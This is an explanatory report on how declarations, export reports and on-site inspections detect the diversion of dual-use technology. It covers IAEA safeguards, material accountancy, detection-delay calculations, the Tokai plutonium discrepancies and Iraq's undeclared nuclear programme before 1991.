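# Declarations, export reports and inspections: how the diversion of dual-use technology is detected

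## What declarations, export reports and inspections can each detect

Dual-use technology is equipment, material, software or know-how with both civil and military uses. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, a solvent used in printing ink can be made into mustard gas in one step, and the processors that train a commercial AI model can train a military one. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the US export regulations (the EAR), defines dual-use items in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* as those with civil applications that can also be used for terrorism, armed forces or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's list includes nuclear materials, lasers, navigation, electronics and computers, according to *Dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the EU regulation.

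Governments seldom want to ban dual-use technology, so they allow its trade on conditions about the buyer, place and purpose. Diversion is the breach of those conditions, when someone moves a controlled item or material from its declared or licensed use, place or owner to a prohibited one. To detect it, authorities require holders to declare what they have and exporters to report what they ship, and they send inspectors to check. Declarations and export reports sometimes give earlier warning than inspections would alone, but this depends largely on the kind of diversion and on who fills in the forms.

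### Removal from a declared stock, and activity nobody declared

If a company declares to its regulator that it holds 1,000 controlled chips in one data hall, then sells 50 to a forbidden buyer, a careful count will find only 950. But counting the chips in that hall can't reveal a second hall across town that the company never declared. As long as all 1,000 declared chips stay in place, every count will match the declaration, even if inspections continue for years.

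Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience with both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, through a system known as safeguards. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) sets three detection objectives for states that have put all their nuclear material under IAEA verification: diversion of declared material at declared places, undeclared production or processing at declared places, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The second objective combines both problems because inspectors know the place but not the activity. For example, an operator might put unreported uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor to produce plutonium.

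Experts have disagreed about whether undeclared activity counts as diversion. The 2001 edition of the glossary described diversion as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, thought this too narrow because a state could then escape the prohibition by declaring nothing. He also counts any prohibited use of material promised to peaceful purposes as diversion, even if the material is never moved. The edition that the IAEA published four months after his paper defines diversion in terms of material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that a state should have declared but did not. Carlson also notes that the agency's 1961 rules applied the word to facilities and equipment. That older meaning is closer to the one used in export control, where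 the diverted item is usually a machine.

### What each instrument contributes

A declaration is a holder's or state's own statement of what it has, where it is and what it is for. The first is called the initial declaration, and later ones are called updates. A declaration detects nothing by itself, but it commits the holder to a claim that someone can later prove false. An unexplained machine in a warehouse becomes evidence once its owner has signed a list that leaves it out. For this to work, omissions must count as claims too. States that have joined the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement under which they declare more than before, are therefore supposed to write "nothing to declare" under any heading where they have nothing, so that they cannot later explain a blank as an oversight.

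An export report is a routine notice to an authority of what an exporter has shipped, to whom, when and in what quantity. It provides information about a buyer that doesn't depend on the buyer's own declarations. If a firm orders twice as many pumps as its declared plant has room for, it is unlikely to report this, but an authority can detect the excess by adding up the suppliers' reports. The authority needs the reports from all the suppliers to do this, because each order may look harmless on its own.

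Export reports differ from authorisation applications and exporters' own records. According to EUR-Lex, an EU exporter applying for an authorisation must name the end-user, destination and end-use, and must keep records of its exports for five years. The application describes only what the exporter expects to happen. The records cover actual exports, but the exporter holds them and they mostly help an investigator who already suspects somebody. A routine export report goes to the authority whether or not anyone is suspicious. It cannot detect what the diverter makes domestically or what happens after delivery, especially resale.

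In an on-site inspection, an outside verifier visits a location to test a claim by counting, measuring, sampling or examining what is there. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* explains the purpose of the various techniques. Material accountancy compares recorded quantities with measured ones. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, so that inspectors can still rely on what they verified last time. Environmental samples pick up traces of nuclear processes and can reveal undeclared work.

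Inspectors can still miss a diversion. The concealment methods the IAEA lists include borrowing material from another facility for the duration of the inspection, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and obstructing access. The U.S. Department of Energy counts only about 270 IAEA inspectors for more than 180 countries with safeguards agreements.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains everything the rules require. In the nuclear case, correctness means that the types, quantities and locations the state lists match reality.

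Inspections are much better at testing whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete. Because the list of declared items is finite, inspectors can measure a random sample and calculate how likely they are to have missed a large falsehood. They have no such list of undeclared sites, and even a thousand clean visits to declared plants provide little evidence about whether a hidden one exists. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, safeguards work dealt almost exclusively with declared inventories until the 1990s. In 1995 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements call for verifying both correctness and completeness.

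Evidence that a declaration is complete has to come largely from outside it. The department's table of sources includes trade and procurement data, commercial satellite images, scientific literature and information from third parties. Export reports belong in this group. They can show a delivery to an address that is not on the list, which a better count of declared stock cannot do. Even these sources cannot prove completeness. The IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances".

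### Why the other party's report is worth more

Suppose an importer receives 100 drums of a controlled chemical, diverts 20 and reports 80. Asking the importer for further reports would add almost no information, because the importer would repeat the same figure. The exporter would report 100 drums, revealing the 20-drum discrepancy.

The exporter's notice is a counterpart report, meaning the other party's report of the same transaction, which an official can compare with the importer's. It is useful because the exporter is independent, with its own books and usually no reason to lie for a customer. To hide the 20 drums, the importer would have to find out what the exporter is going to file and persuade it to file something else. One more person would then know, and one more set of records would have to be altered.

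The IAEA runs such a comparison, called transit matching. It checks reported shipments against reported receipts and sends states a quarterly list of unmatched foreign transfers. It leaves out very small amounts; the cutoff for plutonium is about 16 grams.

According to the glossary, a diverter can falsify records by overstating what left the stock (inventing shipments or discards) or understating what came in (hiding receipts or production). Matching the sender's and recipient's reports can expose an invented shipment, because no recipient confirms it, and a hidden receipt, because the sender reported it. Discards and domestic production involve no second party, so physical measurement is the only independent check on them.

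Matching also fails if the two parties collude (a front company and a complicit seller, for example) or if neither files. Innocent mismatches occur too, such as when a consignment leaves in December and arrives in January, or when two firms weigh it differently. A mismatch is therefore a lead to investigate. The IAEA calls it a discrepancy, and only a discrepancy that nobody can explain may lead to a determination that material is missing.

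### Three questions inside "earlier"

The claim that reporting detects diversion "earlier" mixes three questions: whether the diversion is detected at all, how long after it starts, and whether there is still time to act. The objective of nuclear safeguards mixes them too. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes that objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

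Whether a method detects a diversion, how quickly it does so and whether that leaves time to act are separate questions. A satellite photograph that exposes a secret plant in its eighth year is a very late detection. A report that shows a machine missing after six weeks is fast, but useless for recovering the machine if it crossed a border in the fifth. A three-year delay might be tolerable if the project needs ten years.

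The IAEA uses "detection time" as a planning figure for the time available to detect a diversion, not a record of how long inspectors took. It depends on how much work the diverter still has to do. The agency estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, while starting from low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which material is taken in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it is taken in small amounts. Small removals are harder to notice, but detecting them halfway through means the diverter has only half the material they wanted.

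The date of the first sign of diversion is a fairer measure of how quickly a channel works than the date of the finding, which also reflects how long governments argued. Months or years can pass between the two. Nuclear agreements refer to diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and Carlson explains that this wording means inspectors do not have to find a bomb. But he holds that the IAEA's board still needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, and that the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation from the state.

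### The average delay of periodic inspection

The delay from inspection alone has a simple formula. Let inspectors come every T months, and let each visit detect an ongoing diversion with probability p. If the diversion starts at a random moment between visits, the next visit is on average T/2 months away. Each failed visit costs another T months, and the average number of failures before a success is (1 − p)/p. So:

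mean delay = T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(1/p − 1/2)

With yearly visits that succeed half the time (T = 12, p = 0.5), the mean time to detection is 18 months. If every visit succeeded, it would be 6 months. With p = 0.1 it is 114 months, or nine and a half years. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, which happens when inspectors do not know about a site.

Assuming that diversion starts at a random time favours the inspectors. A diverter who knows the calendar will start the day after they leave, which adds half an interval to the mean delay and makes it T/p, or 24 months in the example. In the model of *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has fewer visits than there are time periods, the other side may violate several times, and both do best to randomise. The inspector's best strategy depends only on the number of periods and visits remaining, so the inspector need not know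 how many violations the other side has planned. If visits came at random, at a steady average rate of one a year, the mean delay in the example would still be 24 months. But the chance of detection in the first three months would be about 12%, compared with zero for a diverter who had timed the start to a fixed calendar.

The other assumption is that each visit has the same chance of detecting diversion, whatever earlier visits missed. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models that allow for both false alarms and non-detection, and p here is one minus the probability of non-detection. In practice, failures to detect are often not independent. Suppose p is 0.5 because half of all diverters have a hiding place that always works. Then half are detected at the first visit, after six months on average, and the rest never are, so the 18-month mean applies to neither group.

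The mean delay for reports is calculated the same way, with a filing lag added. If a monthly report is due a month after the period ends and exposes a diversion one time in ten, the mean delay is 10.5 months. That is shorter than for the yearly inspection, even though each report is five times less likely to expose the diversion. But the assumption that each check is a fresh chance of detection is even weaker for reports than for inspections. An exporter who has invented an end-user will name the same one every month, so twelve reports may provide only one chance of catching the lie.

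### Reports that tell inspectors where to go

Reports can help more by directing inspections than by detecting diversion themselves. In a simple example, one of 100 sites is diverting technology, and inspectors can visit 10 sites a year. A visit to the right site detects the diversion with probability 0.9. If inspectors choose sites at random, their chance of detecting the diversion in a year is 10/100 × 0.9, or 9%.

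Suppose reports flag 20 sites as odd, and the diverter is among them with probability 0.8. If inspectors visit 10 of the 20, their chance of finding the diversion is 0.8 × 10/20 × 0.9, or 36%, four times as high as with random choice and the same staff. If they do this every year with fresh flags, the mean delay by the delay formula is about 27 months, compared with more than ten years for random choice. At least 19 of the 20 flagged sites are innocent, so most visits will still find nothing.

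These results depend on the diverter having a 0.8 probability of being flagged. A diverter that writes the only report on itself has every reason to make that report look ordinary. If the report looks just like everyone else's, the diverter's probability of being among the 20 flagged sites is only 0.2, and the inspectors' chance of success falls back to 9%, which erases the whole gain from flagging. If the report looks cleaner than those of honest sites, which contain honest mistakes, the flags steer inspectors away from the diverter, and they would do better choosing sites at random.

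| Chance that the flags include the diverter | All 10 visits to flagged sites | 7 visits to flagged sites, 3 to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 9% |
| 0 | 0% | 3% |

Keeping a few random visits in reserve lowers detection by ten percentage points when the reports are good and raises it by only three when the diverter controls them. An authority gains more from obtaining a report that the diverter did not write than from reserving random visits.

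## Nuclear material accounting under comprehensive safeguards agreements

States have reported their nuclear material to international inspectors for more than fifty years. No other dual-use technology has been subject to both declarations and inspections for as long. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which the agency verifies all their nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for these agreements.

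Comprehensive safeguards agreements rely mainly on material accountancy, supplemented by seals and cameras. The state keeps records of the nuclear material in each material balance area, and the IAEA checks them. A material balance area can be a whole reactor or one part of a fuel factory, as long as staff can measure all the nuclear material that crosses its boundary and, from time to time, all the material inside it.

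### What a state reports, and how late it may be

The cycle starts before any material arrives, when the state sends the IAEA design information for each facility: its purpose, capacity, location and layout, how material will flow through it and how the operator will account for that material. The IAEA uses this to decide where to draw the material balance areas, where to measure and where to put cameras and seals. If an operator declares a capacity of 100 tonnes a year but later reports processing 60, inspectors can ask what happens in the idle time.

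The state then submits an initial report listing all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. The IAEA uses it to set up an inventory for the whole country, which it updates from later reports and its own findings. Without the initial report, it would have no opening balance to compare later figures with. Some states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", the original version of which suspended both the initial report and the IAEA's right to verify it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency can no longer draw a conclusion about states that still use this version. According to the IAEA, 15 states still did in 2024.

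After that, the state sends inventory change reports, which cover material that entered or left a balance area or was produced or consumed in a reactor. Each entry lists the batch, the date and, for a transfer, the sending and receiving areas. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangements, General Part* (2017), a template for the technical annex to an agreement, adds codes for the kind of change, the physical and chemical form of the material and the measurement point.

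About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring or counting everything in the balance area. The state then sends a list of every batch and a material balance report that compares the measured total with the total in the books.

The table gives the deadline for each report under the IAEA's model agreement and the longest delay it permits.

| Report | Deadline for sending it | Longest delay |
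|---|---|---|
| Design information, existing plant | While the two sides negotiate the technical annex, which they should try to finish within 90 days | About 90 days, or longer if both agree |
| Design information, new plant | As early as possible before nuclear material arrives; the annex sets the limit | Depends on the annex |
| Initial report | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect | About 60 days |
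| Inventory change report | 30 days after the end of the month of the change | About 60 days |
| Batch list and material balance report | 30 days after the physical inventory | About 13 months after a loss, with yearly inventories |
| Notice of an export | Normally two weeks before the operator prepares the material for shipping | None, as it comes in advance |
| Notice of an import | By the day the receiving state takes responsibility | None |
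| Special report of a suspected loss | Without delay | No fixed number of days |

The 60-day figure for an inventory change applies to a change on the first day of a month. If a plant receives plutonium on 1 January, the state has until 2 March to send its report. If every state used all the time allowed, changes spread evenly over the month would reach the IAEA after about 45 days on average. The deadline can also fall later, because it runs from the month in which a change occurred "or [was] established". If an operator discovers in June that a January measurement was wrong, the correction is due at the end of July.

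Governments can set shorter reporting deadlines for their own plants. A US regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires plants to report material to the national authorities within 10 days of receiving it. The month-end reporting system in INFCIRC/153 is a compromise from the early 1970s, when states reported on paper.

These delays apply to changes that are reported honestly. A diverter who removes plutonium on 2 January will not enter the removal in the January report, so that report will not reveal it even if it arrives on time in March. The first report that could show a discrepancy with the books is the material balance report, because it requires someone to measure the remaining material. If the last inventory was on 1 January, that report may arrive 13 months after the removal, and it can reveal the removal only if the closing inventory is measured honestly.

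### Matching the two ends of a shipment

Exports are the only part of the cycle on which a second government files its own report. Under INFCIRC/153, the exporting state must notify the IAEA in advance of any transfer larger than one "effective kilogram", even if it is split into smaller shipments to the same country within three months. This unit weights material by its usefulness for weapons. One effective kilogram equals one kilogram of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, the level typical of reactor fuel.

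Advance notice gives inspectors time to identify the material, measure it if possible and seal the container before it leaves. The importing state sends its own notice, so inspectors can also be present when the seal is broken. Both states then record the transfer in their inventory change reports. The exporter names the recipient and the importer names the origin, so the IAEA can match the two reports.

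Suppose a shipment leaves on 1 March and should arrive on 1 May. The exporter's report is due by 30 April and the importer's by 30 June. If the importer hides the material and files nothing, the missing report becomes apparent at the start of July, four months after departure. The IAEA's quarterly list of unmatched transfers may take up to three months more to reach the two governments. The concealment could be discovered earlier if someone followed up the advance notice.

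The IAEA also compares quantities. If the shipper books 100.0 kg and the receiver measures 99.6 kg, the 0.4 kg is a shipper/receiver difference, which has a separate line in the material balance report. Recording it separately keeps a loss in transit from being hidden among the receiver's own measurement errors and makes it possible to add up the differences over many shipments. A 0.4 kg difference in one shipment could come from scales that disagree, but the same shortfall in every shipment needs an explanation.

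Matching shipment and receipt reports also works for transfers within a country, such as between a reactor and a fuel store, but it is a much weaker check there. Under INFCIRC/153, the state submits all the reports, so the same authority reports both the shipment and the receipt. Comparing them can reveal a clerical error or theft at one plant, but a government that wants to divert material can make both entries agree.

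Full accountancy starts only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Before that stage, a state that exports uranium to a country without nuclear weapons reports the quantity, composition and destination to the IAEA, and the importing state reports the quantity and composition. Neither has to report if the purpose is non-nuclear. The model agreement does not require reports on exports of equipment such as centrifuge parts, which states began to report every quarter only under the Additional Protocol.

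### What inspectors do with the reports

Inspectors start by checking the plant's records against the reports the state sent to the IAEA, and its accounting records against its operating records. From a reactor's power log, for instance, they can estimate how much plutonium should have formed in its fuel. To hide some of that plutonium, an operator would have to alter the power log, the fuel movement records and the accounts consistently. The state must ensure that plants keep these records for at least five years, so inspectors can check old entries.

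Inspectors then count and measure the material. Fuel assemblies are large and have serial numbers, so they are fairly easy to count. Powders and liquids need weighing, and inspectors take samples for laboratory analysis. Portable detectors, which pick up the gamma rays or neutrons the material emits, are quicker than laboratory work but less accurate. INFCIRC/153 makes the IAEA's own measurements part of verification because an audit alone would only show that the operator's figures agree with each other.

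After measuring the contents of a container, an inspector can seal it. If the seal is intact a year later, the inspector doesn't have to measure them again. Cameras watch the places where material could leave, such as the pool in which spent fuel cools. The IAEA increasingly receives this information remotely. In the year to June 2025, IAEA records show, the agency approved routine remote data transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Remote transmission speeds up detection because inspectors don't have to wait for their next visit to learn that a camera has stopped working.

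Inspectors also compare the building with the design information. An unexplained pipe between two tanks could let an operator draw off solution before inspectors measure it, and every later measurement would then be accurate but omit the removed material. The IAEA therefore tries to inspect reprocessing plants during construction, before concrete and radiation make the pipes inaccessible.

### How much, and how soon

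INFCIRC/153 leaves the IAEA to define timely detection and a significant quantity. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA plans to detect diversion of that amount.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
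| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more), fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The reports are too slow to meet these goals for the most dangerous material. A state may take up to 60 days to report that it has moved separated plutonium, which is twice the one-month timeliness goal. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the IAEA therefore has to rely on cameras, seals and frequent interim inspections, with the reports as a basis for checking. The 60-day limit is within the three-month goal for spent fuel. A balance report for low-enriched uranium may take 13 months, slightly longer than the goal, but inspectors normally attend the physical inventory and do not have to wait for the report.

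The IAEA uses the same figures to decide where to send inspectors. It now analyses the routes by which each state could obtain weapon material and sorts them by how long it estimates each would take: up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. It checks short routes and those that involve sensitive material more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had used the latest version of this method for 45 states. In almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell, so the method mainly changes where inspectors focus their effort.

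### Material unaccounted for

The central calculation in nuclear accountancy is simple subtraction. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between what the books predict and what the operator finds:

MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. Its book inventory at the end of the year is 250 kg. If the operator measures 245 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kg.

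Those 5 kg could be in a bomb programme. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, explained in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that they could also still be in the plant, somewhere the operator did not measure them, or that there could be no shortfall, only a measurement error. MUF can even be negative, when an operator finds more plutonium than the books show. Since a fuel factory does not create plutonium, a negative figure means there is an error in the measurements or the books.

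For this reason, INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy along with each MUF. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances add up:

σ(MUF) = √(σ²(opening) + σ²(increases) + σ²(decreases) + σ²(closing))

Here σ is the standard deviation of each measurement. In a plant with a large flow and a small stock, the flow terms dominate. MUF is therefore much less useful at a big reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent fuel in acid to extract plutonium, than at a power reactor, where inspectors mostly count fuel assemblies.

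The IAEA expects a reprocessing plant to close its plutonium balance with an error of about 1%. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error means that the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (MUF) is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, the IAEA would have to ignore any MUF below 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. If somebody took 8 kg, the chance that MUF would exceed that threshold is about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody took anything, so the yearly balance would provide almost no information about whether a bomb's worth was missing. For a 95% chance of detection, the diverter would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

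Averaging over more measurements reduces the effect of independent errors, but not of errors the measurements share. If the plant measures 400 batches of 20 kg, each with an independent error of 1%, the errors partly cancel and the total is uncertain by only 4 kg. But if a badly calibrated tank makes every batch measure 1% too high, the errors add up to 80 kg. Operators therefore have to find and remove the shared errors.

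The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the IAEA's accounting methods at the time appeared unable to detect with high confidence the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year at plants reprocessing much more than about 100 tonnes of spent fuel annually. A rough calculation is consistent with this. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so 100 tonnes contain about 1,000 kg. Detecting the loss of a bomb's worth, taken as 8 kg, with 95% confidence and a 5% false-alarm rate requires a measurement error with a standard deviation of no more than 2.4 kg, or 0.24% of the plutonium. Japan was then building a plant at Rokkasho to reprocess 800 tonnes a year.

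One remedy is to calculate the balance more often, a technique called near-real-time accountancy. In the example, a monthly balance would cover about 667 kg and have an error of about 6.7 kg, so a sudden loss of 22 kg would be detectable within weeks with the same confidence. But a diverter who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would still have 8 kg after a year, and if the same errors affect every balance, the twelve balances added together would be as uncertain as a single annual one. The office called the technique unproven at this scale. It also pointed out that a state can always defeat a goal of this kind by taking the same amount over a longer period, although the delay has some value.

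The office reasonably warned against judging safeguards by measurement error alone, because cameras, containment and design checks block some ways of removing material and make others less likely. Even if a diversion can't be distinguished from measurement error in the material balance, the diverter still has to carry the plutonium past radiation detectors. But the office conceded that the contribution of these measures is very difficult to quantify, so nobody can say how much of the 263 kg gap they close.

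### The plutonium differences at Tokai

Two plants at Tokai, on Japan's Pacific coast, had differences of this size. One was a plutonium fuel factory that opened in 1988. By 1994 its measured inventory was about 70 kg less than its records showed, a shortfall of almost nine significant quantities, which the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington, publicised in May of that year. The operator attributed the shortfall to plutonium dust stuck inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material. It cleaned out and replaced equipment, and by late 1996 the difference was below 10 kg.

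The neighbouring reprocessing plant took much longer. In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that the plant, which had been running since 1977, had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected, a shortfall of about 3%, or nearly 26 significant quantities. In April the government revised the figure to 59 kg, after attributing most of the gap to plutonium in the plant's waste and to radioactive decay. The expected amount was an estimate, calculated from how much plutonium the fuel had produced in reactors, so nobody could check it by repeating a measurement.

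There was no evidence of diversion at either plant, so these cases can't show how long the system takes to detect diversion, only how long it can take to rule it out. The accounts showed a difference while it was still growing, but it took years of cleaning, sampling and recalculation to find out whether the cause was innocent. A diverter could have offered the same explanations. If someone had taken 8 kg from the reprocessing plant in the 1980s, this would have been a small part of a much larger difference that everyone expected to be waste.

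### How many items to check

The diverter in these calculations keeps accurate records and hopes that the loss looks like measurement error. An operator can instead falsify the records by taking 8 kg, replacing the real items with dummies and listing the material as still present. The balance report then shows a MUF of zero, and only a physical check of the listed items will reveal the diversion.

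To find how large a random sample inspectors need, let N be the number of items on the list, d the number of false ones, and β the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors are willing to accept. If they check n items, each false item escapes with probability of about 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

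Suppose a store contains 200 items of 0.5 kg of plutonium each. To obtain 8 kg, a diverter must empty 16 of them, so d = 16. With β = 0.1, the formula gives n ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/16)), or about 27 items. Inspectors who check 27 items therefore have about a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. The exact chance is 91%, because they do not check the same item twice.

The number of checks needed depends on how the diverter spreads the loss. Taking half the plutonium from 32 items also yields 8 kg, and the formula requires only 14 checks, but the instrument must distinguish a half-full item from a full one. Taking 8% from all 200 leaves every item short, so a single check would be enough if the inspector could reliably measure an 8% difference. Quick checks that cannot measure that difference would miss the diversion, however many the inspector made. Inspectors therefore combine many quick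 measurements with a few slow, accurate ones.

The number of items inspectors must check also grows with the size of the stock. In a store with 2,000 such items, a diverter still needs only 16 of them, and inspectors have to check about 268. The calculation depends on the operator's list of items. The operator must hand it over before learning which items the inspectors will choose, otherwise the operator could put the dummies among the items that won't be checked.

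### The IAEA's workload and the division of labour

The IAEA reported that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and drew conclusions for 179 of them, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the agency's annual statement by the Egyptian outlet elbalad.news. It also reported nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the number of states at 191 and adds figures for equipment, taken from an IAEA video. The table compares these figures with the IAEA's totals for 2023 and with an IAEA leaflet from around 2018 hosted by the American Nuclear Society.

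| | Around 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 | – | Over 1,400 |
| Field verifications | 3,011 | 3,136 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | – |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 | Nearly 1,400 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | – | 1,768 | Over 2,800 |

The number of visits has hardly changed, while the number of places has grown. According to the leaflet, the material under safeguards amounted to 212,814 significant quantities around 2018. Massimo Aparo, the IAEA's head of safeguards, said when presenting the 2024 results that the amount continues to increase. The most visible growth is in satellite images, which inspectors can use without travelling.

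Nearly 3,000 visits a year to 1,400 places is about one visit per place every six months. If the visits were evenly spaced and each had a 90% chance of detecting an ongoing diversion, the mean delay before detection would be about 3.7 months. That is well within the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium but much too long for separated plutonium. The IAEA can meet the shorter goal for plutonium only by visiting some plants far more often than others, and it needs the states' reports to identify those plants.

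The reports also list the location, number and kind of items inspectors should expect at each plant, so inspectors can test 27 items instead of conducting an open-ended search. In a guide for states on providing information, the IAEA (2016) calls their declarations the basis of its verification work and notes that late or poor ones make it less efficient. Inspections make it risky to send false reports. An operator who lists 16 dummies as plutonium faces a 90% chance of exposure at the next inventory check.

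At some fuel factories, operators enter receipts and shipments every day into a computer record that they cannot later alter, and inspectors arrive at short notice to compare the latest entries with the material present. The operator has to commit to a figure before knowing whether anyone will check it, and the delay between an event and its declaration falls from as much as 60 days to about one. To hide a diversion, an operator would have to enter false figures every day, knowing that inspectors could arrive on any day.

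This faster reporting still covers only the plants that a state has declared. In Iraq, inspectors were visiting declared sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme, partly in nearby buildings.

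## Iraq and North Korea: an undeclared programme and a false first declaration

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors in Iraq visited only Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. They had access to four locations there: two research reactors, a store for fresh fuel and a very small fuel fabrication plant. Richard Hooper, who took part in 15 inspections of Iraq after the war, lists them in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews with former inspectors by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

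The IAEA sent a single inspector to Iraq twice a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*. Iraq knew the date long in advance, usually refused visas to anyone without a Soviet or East European passport, and sent an official to accompany the visitor everywhere, even to dinner. Each visit lasted two days at most, so the agency spent no more than four inspector-days a year there. Thome (1992), a former member of the team that inspected Iraq after the war, writes that the agency's knowledge of Iraq was limited to what it learned on these visits.

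The inspector checked the reactors, measured the fuel and looked into the store. Nothing there led the IAEA to accuse Iraq of diversion. Carlson notes that the agency's board did not find Iraq in non-compliance until 1991. The routine inspections may well have been accurate about everything they covered, because the declared fuel was present.

### Work that never entered the accounts

The weapons programme started at Tuwaitha too. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq surrounded the centre with an earth bank more than 30 metres high. Safeguards inspectors had never entered the new research area behind it. The Washington Institute quotes Demetrius Perricos, who led the first post-war inspection, as saying that Iraq did most of its secret development work there.

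Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium. Electromagnetic separation uses large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions, so that the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. Iraq developed the method at Tuwaitha and built a production plant at Tarmiya, an undeclared site. It also worked on centrifuges, which separate the two kinds of uranium by spinning a gas very fast. The IAEA later established that chemists at Tuwaitha had studied chemical enrichment on a laboratory scale, hoping to supply the magnets with slightly enriched uranium. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), staff in Tuwaitha's radiochemical laboratory also recovered about five grams of plutonium in three campaigns, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

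Nuclear accountancy could not reveal Iraq's secret enrichment because Iraq left the uranium out of its accounts entirely, so they still balanced. Iraq extracted uranium from its own phosphate mine, so no foreign seller could report it.

The enrichment work was in buildings that inspectors never entered, so more frequent inspections of the same four locations would not have helped. If a state's information was inadequate, the IAEA had the right to request a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine effort or the usual places, but it had never used that right at an undeclared site. Jacques Baute, who later worked full-time on the IAEA's Iraq team, explains in the PNNL interviews that governments had designed the system assuming that a country that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep its promise.

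### The plan to take declared fuel

In 1990 Iraq also planned a diversion of the kind that accountancy is meant to detect. Soon after invading Kuwait on 2 August, it began a crash programme to make a weapon from the highly enriched uranium in the fuel of its Soviet- and French-supplied research reactors. All of that fuel was under safeguards. The IAEA learned of the plan from Iraqi officials in 1995.

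An inspector could have noticed missing fuel, since it was on Iraq's list, but perhaps too late. Routine visits took place in April and November, so fuel removed the day after a visit could have gone unnoticed for about five or seven months. Both gaps were far longer than the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium. Baute notes that Iraq could also use the inspected buildings for other work between visits.

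Iraq did not carry the plan through. The IAEA judged that the plan could have produced enough material for a device sooner than domestic enrichment, provided that Iraq solved the technical problems. A count of the fuel in April 1991 might have exposed the diversion, but only after Iraq had extracted the uranium.

### How the programme came to light

Security Council resolution 687, the ceasefire resolution of April 1991, gave inspectors powers that no safeguards agreement contains. They could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, interview anybody and demand any document. It also required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes. On 19 April Iraq declared that it had no prohibited nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted only to what it had reported before the war and to peaceful research at Tuwaitha, as the inspector David Kay recalls in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost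 Built His Bomb*.

The first team arrived in mid-May and photographed the halls at Tarmiya, which Iraqi officials presented as an ordinary industrial plant. After examining the photographs in Vienna, a veteran of the US wartime bomb project said that one hall was for enriching uranium to about 5% and the other for enriching it further, as at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. On the second inspection, the team photographed a truck carrying a huge circular magnet while Iraqi soldiers fired shots. When the third team came in early July, Iraq gave it a new declaration describing the enrichment plant.

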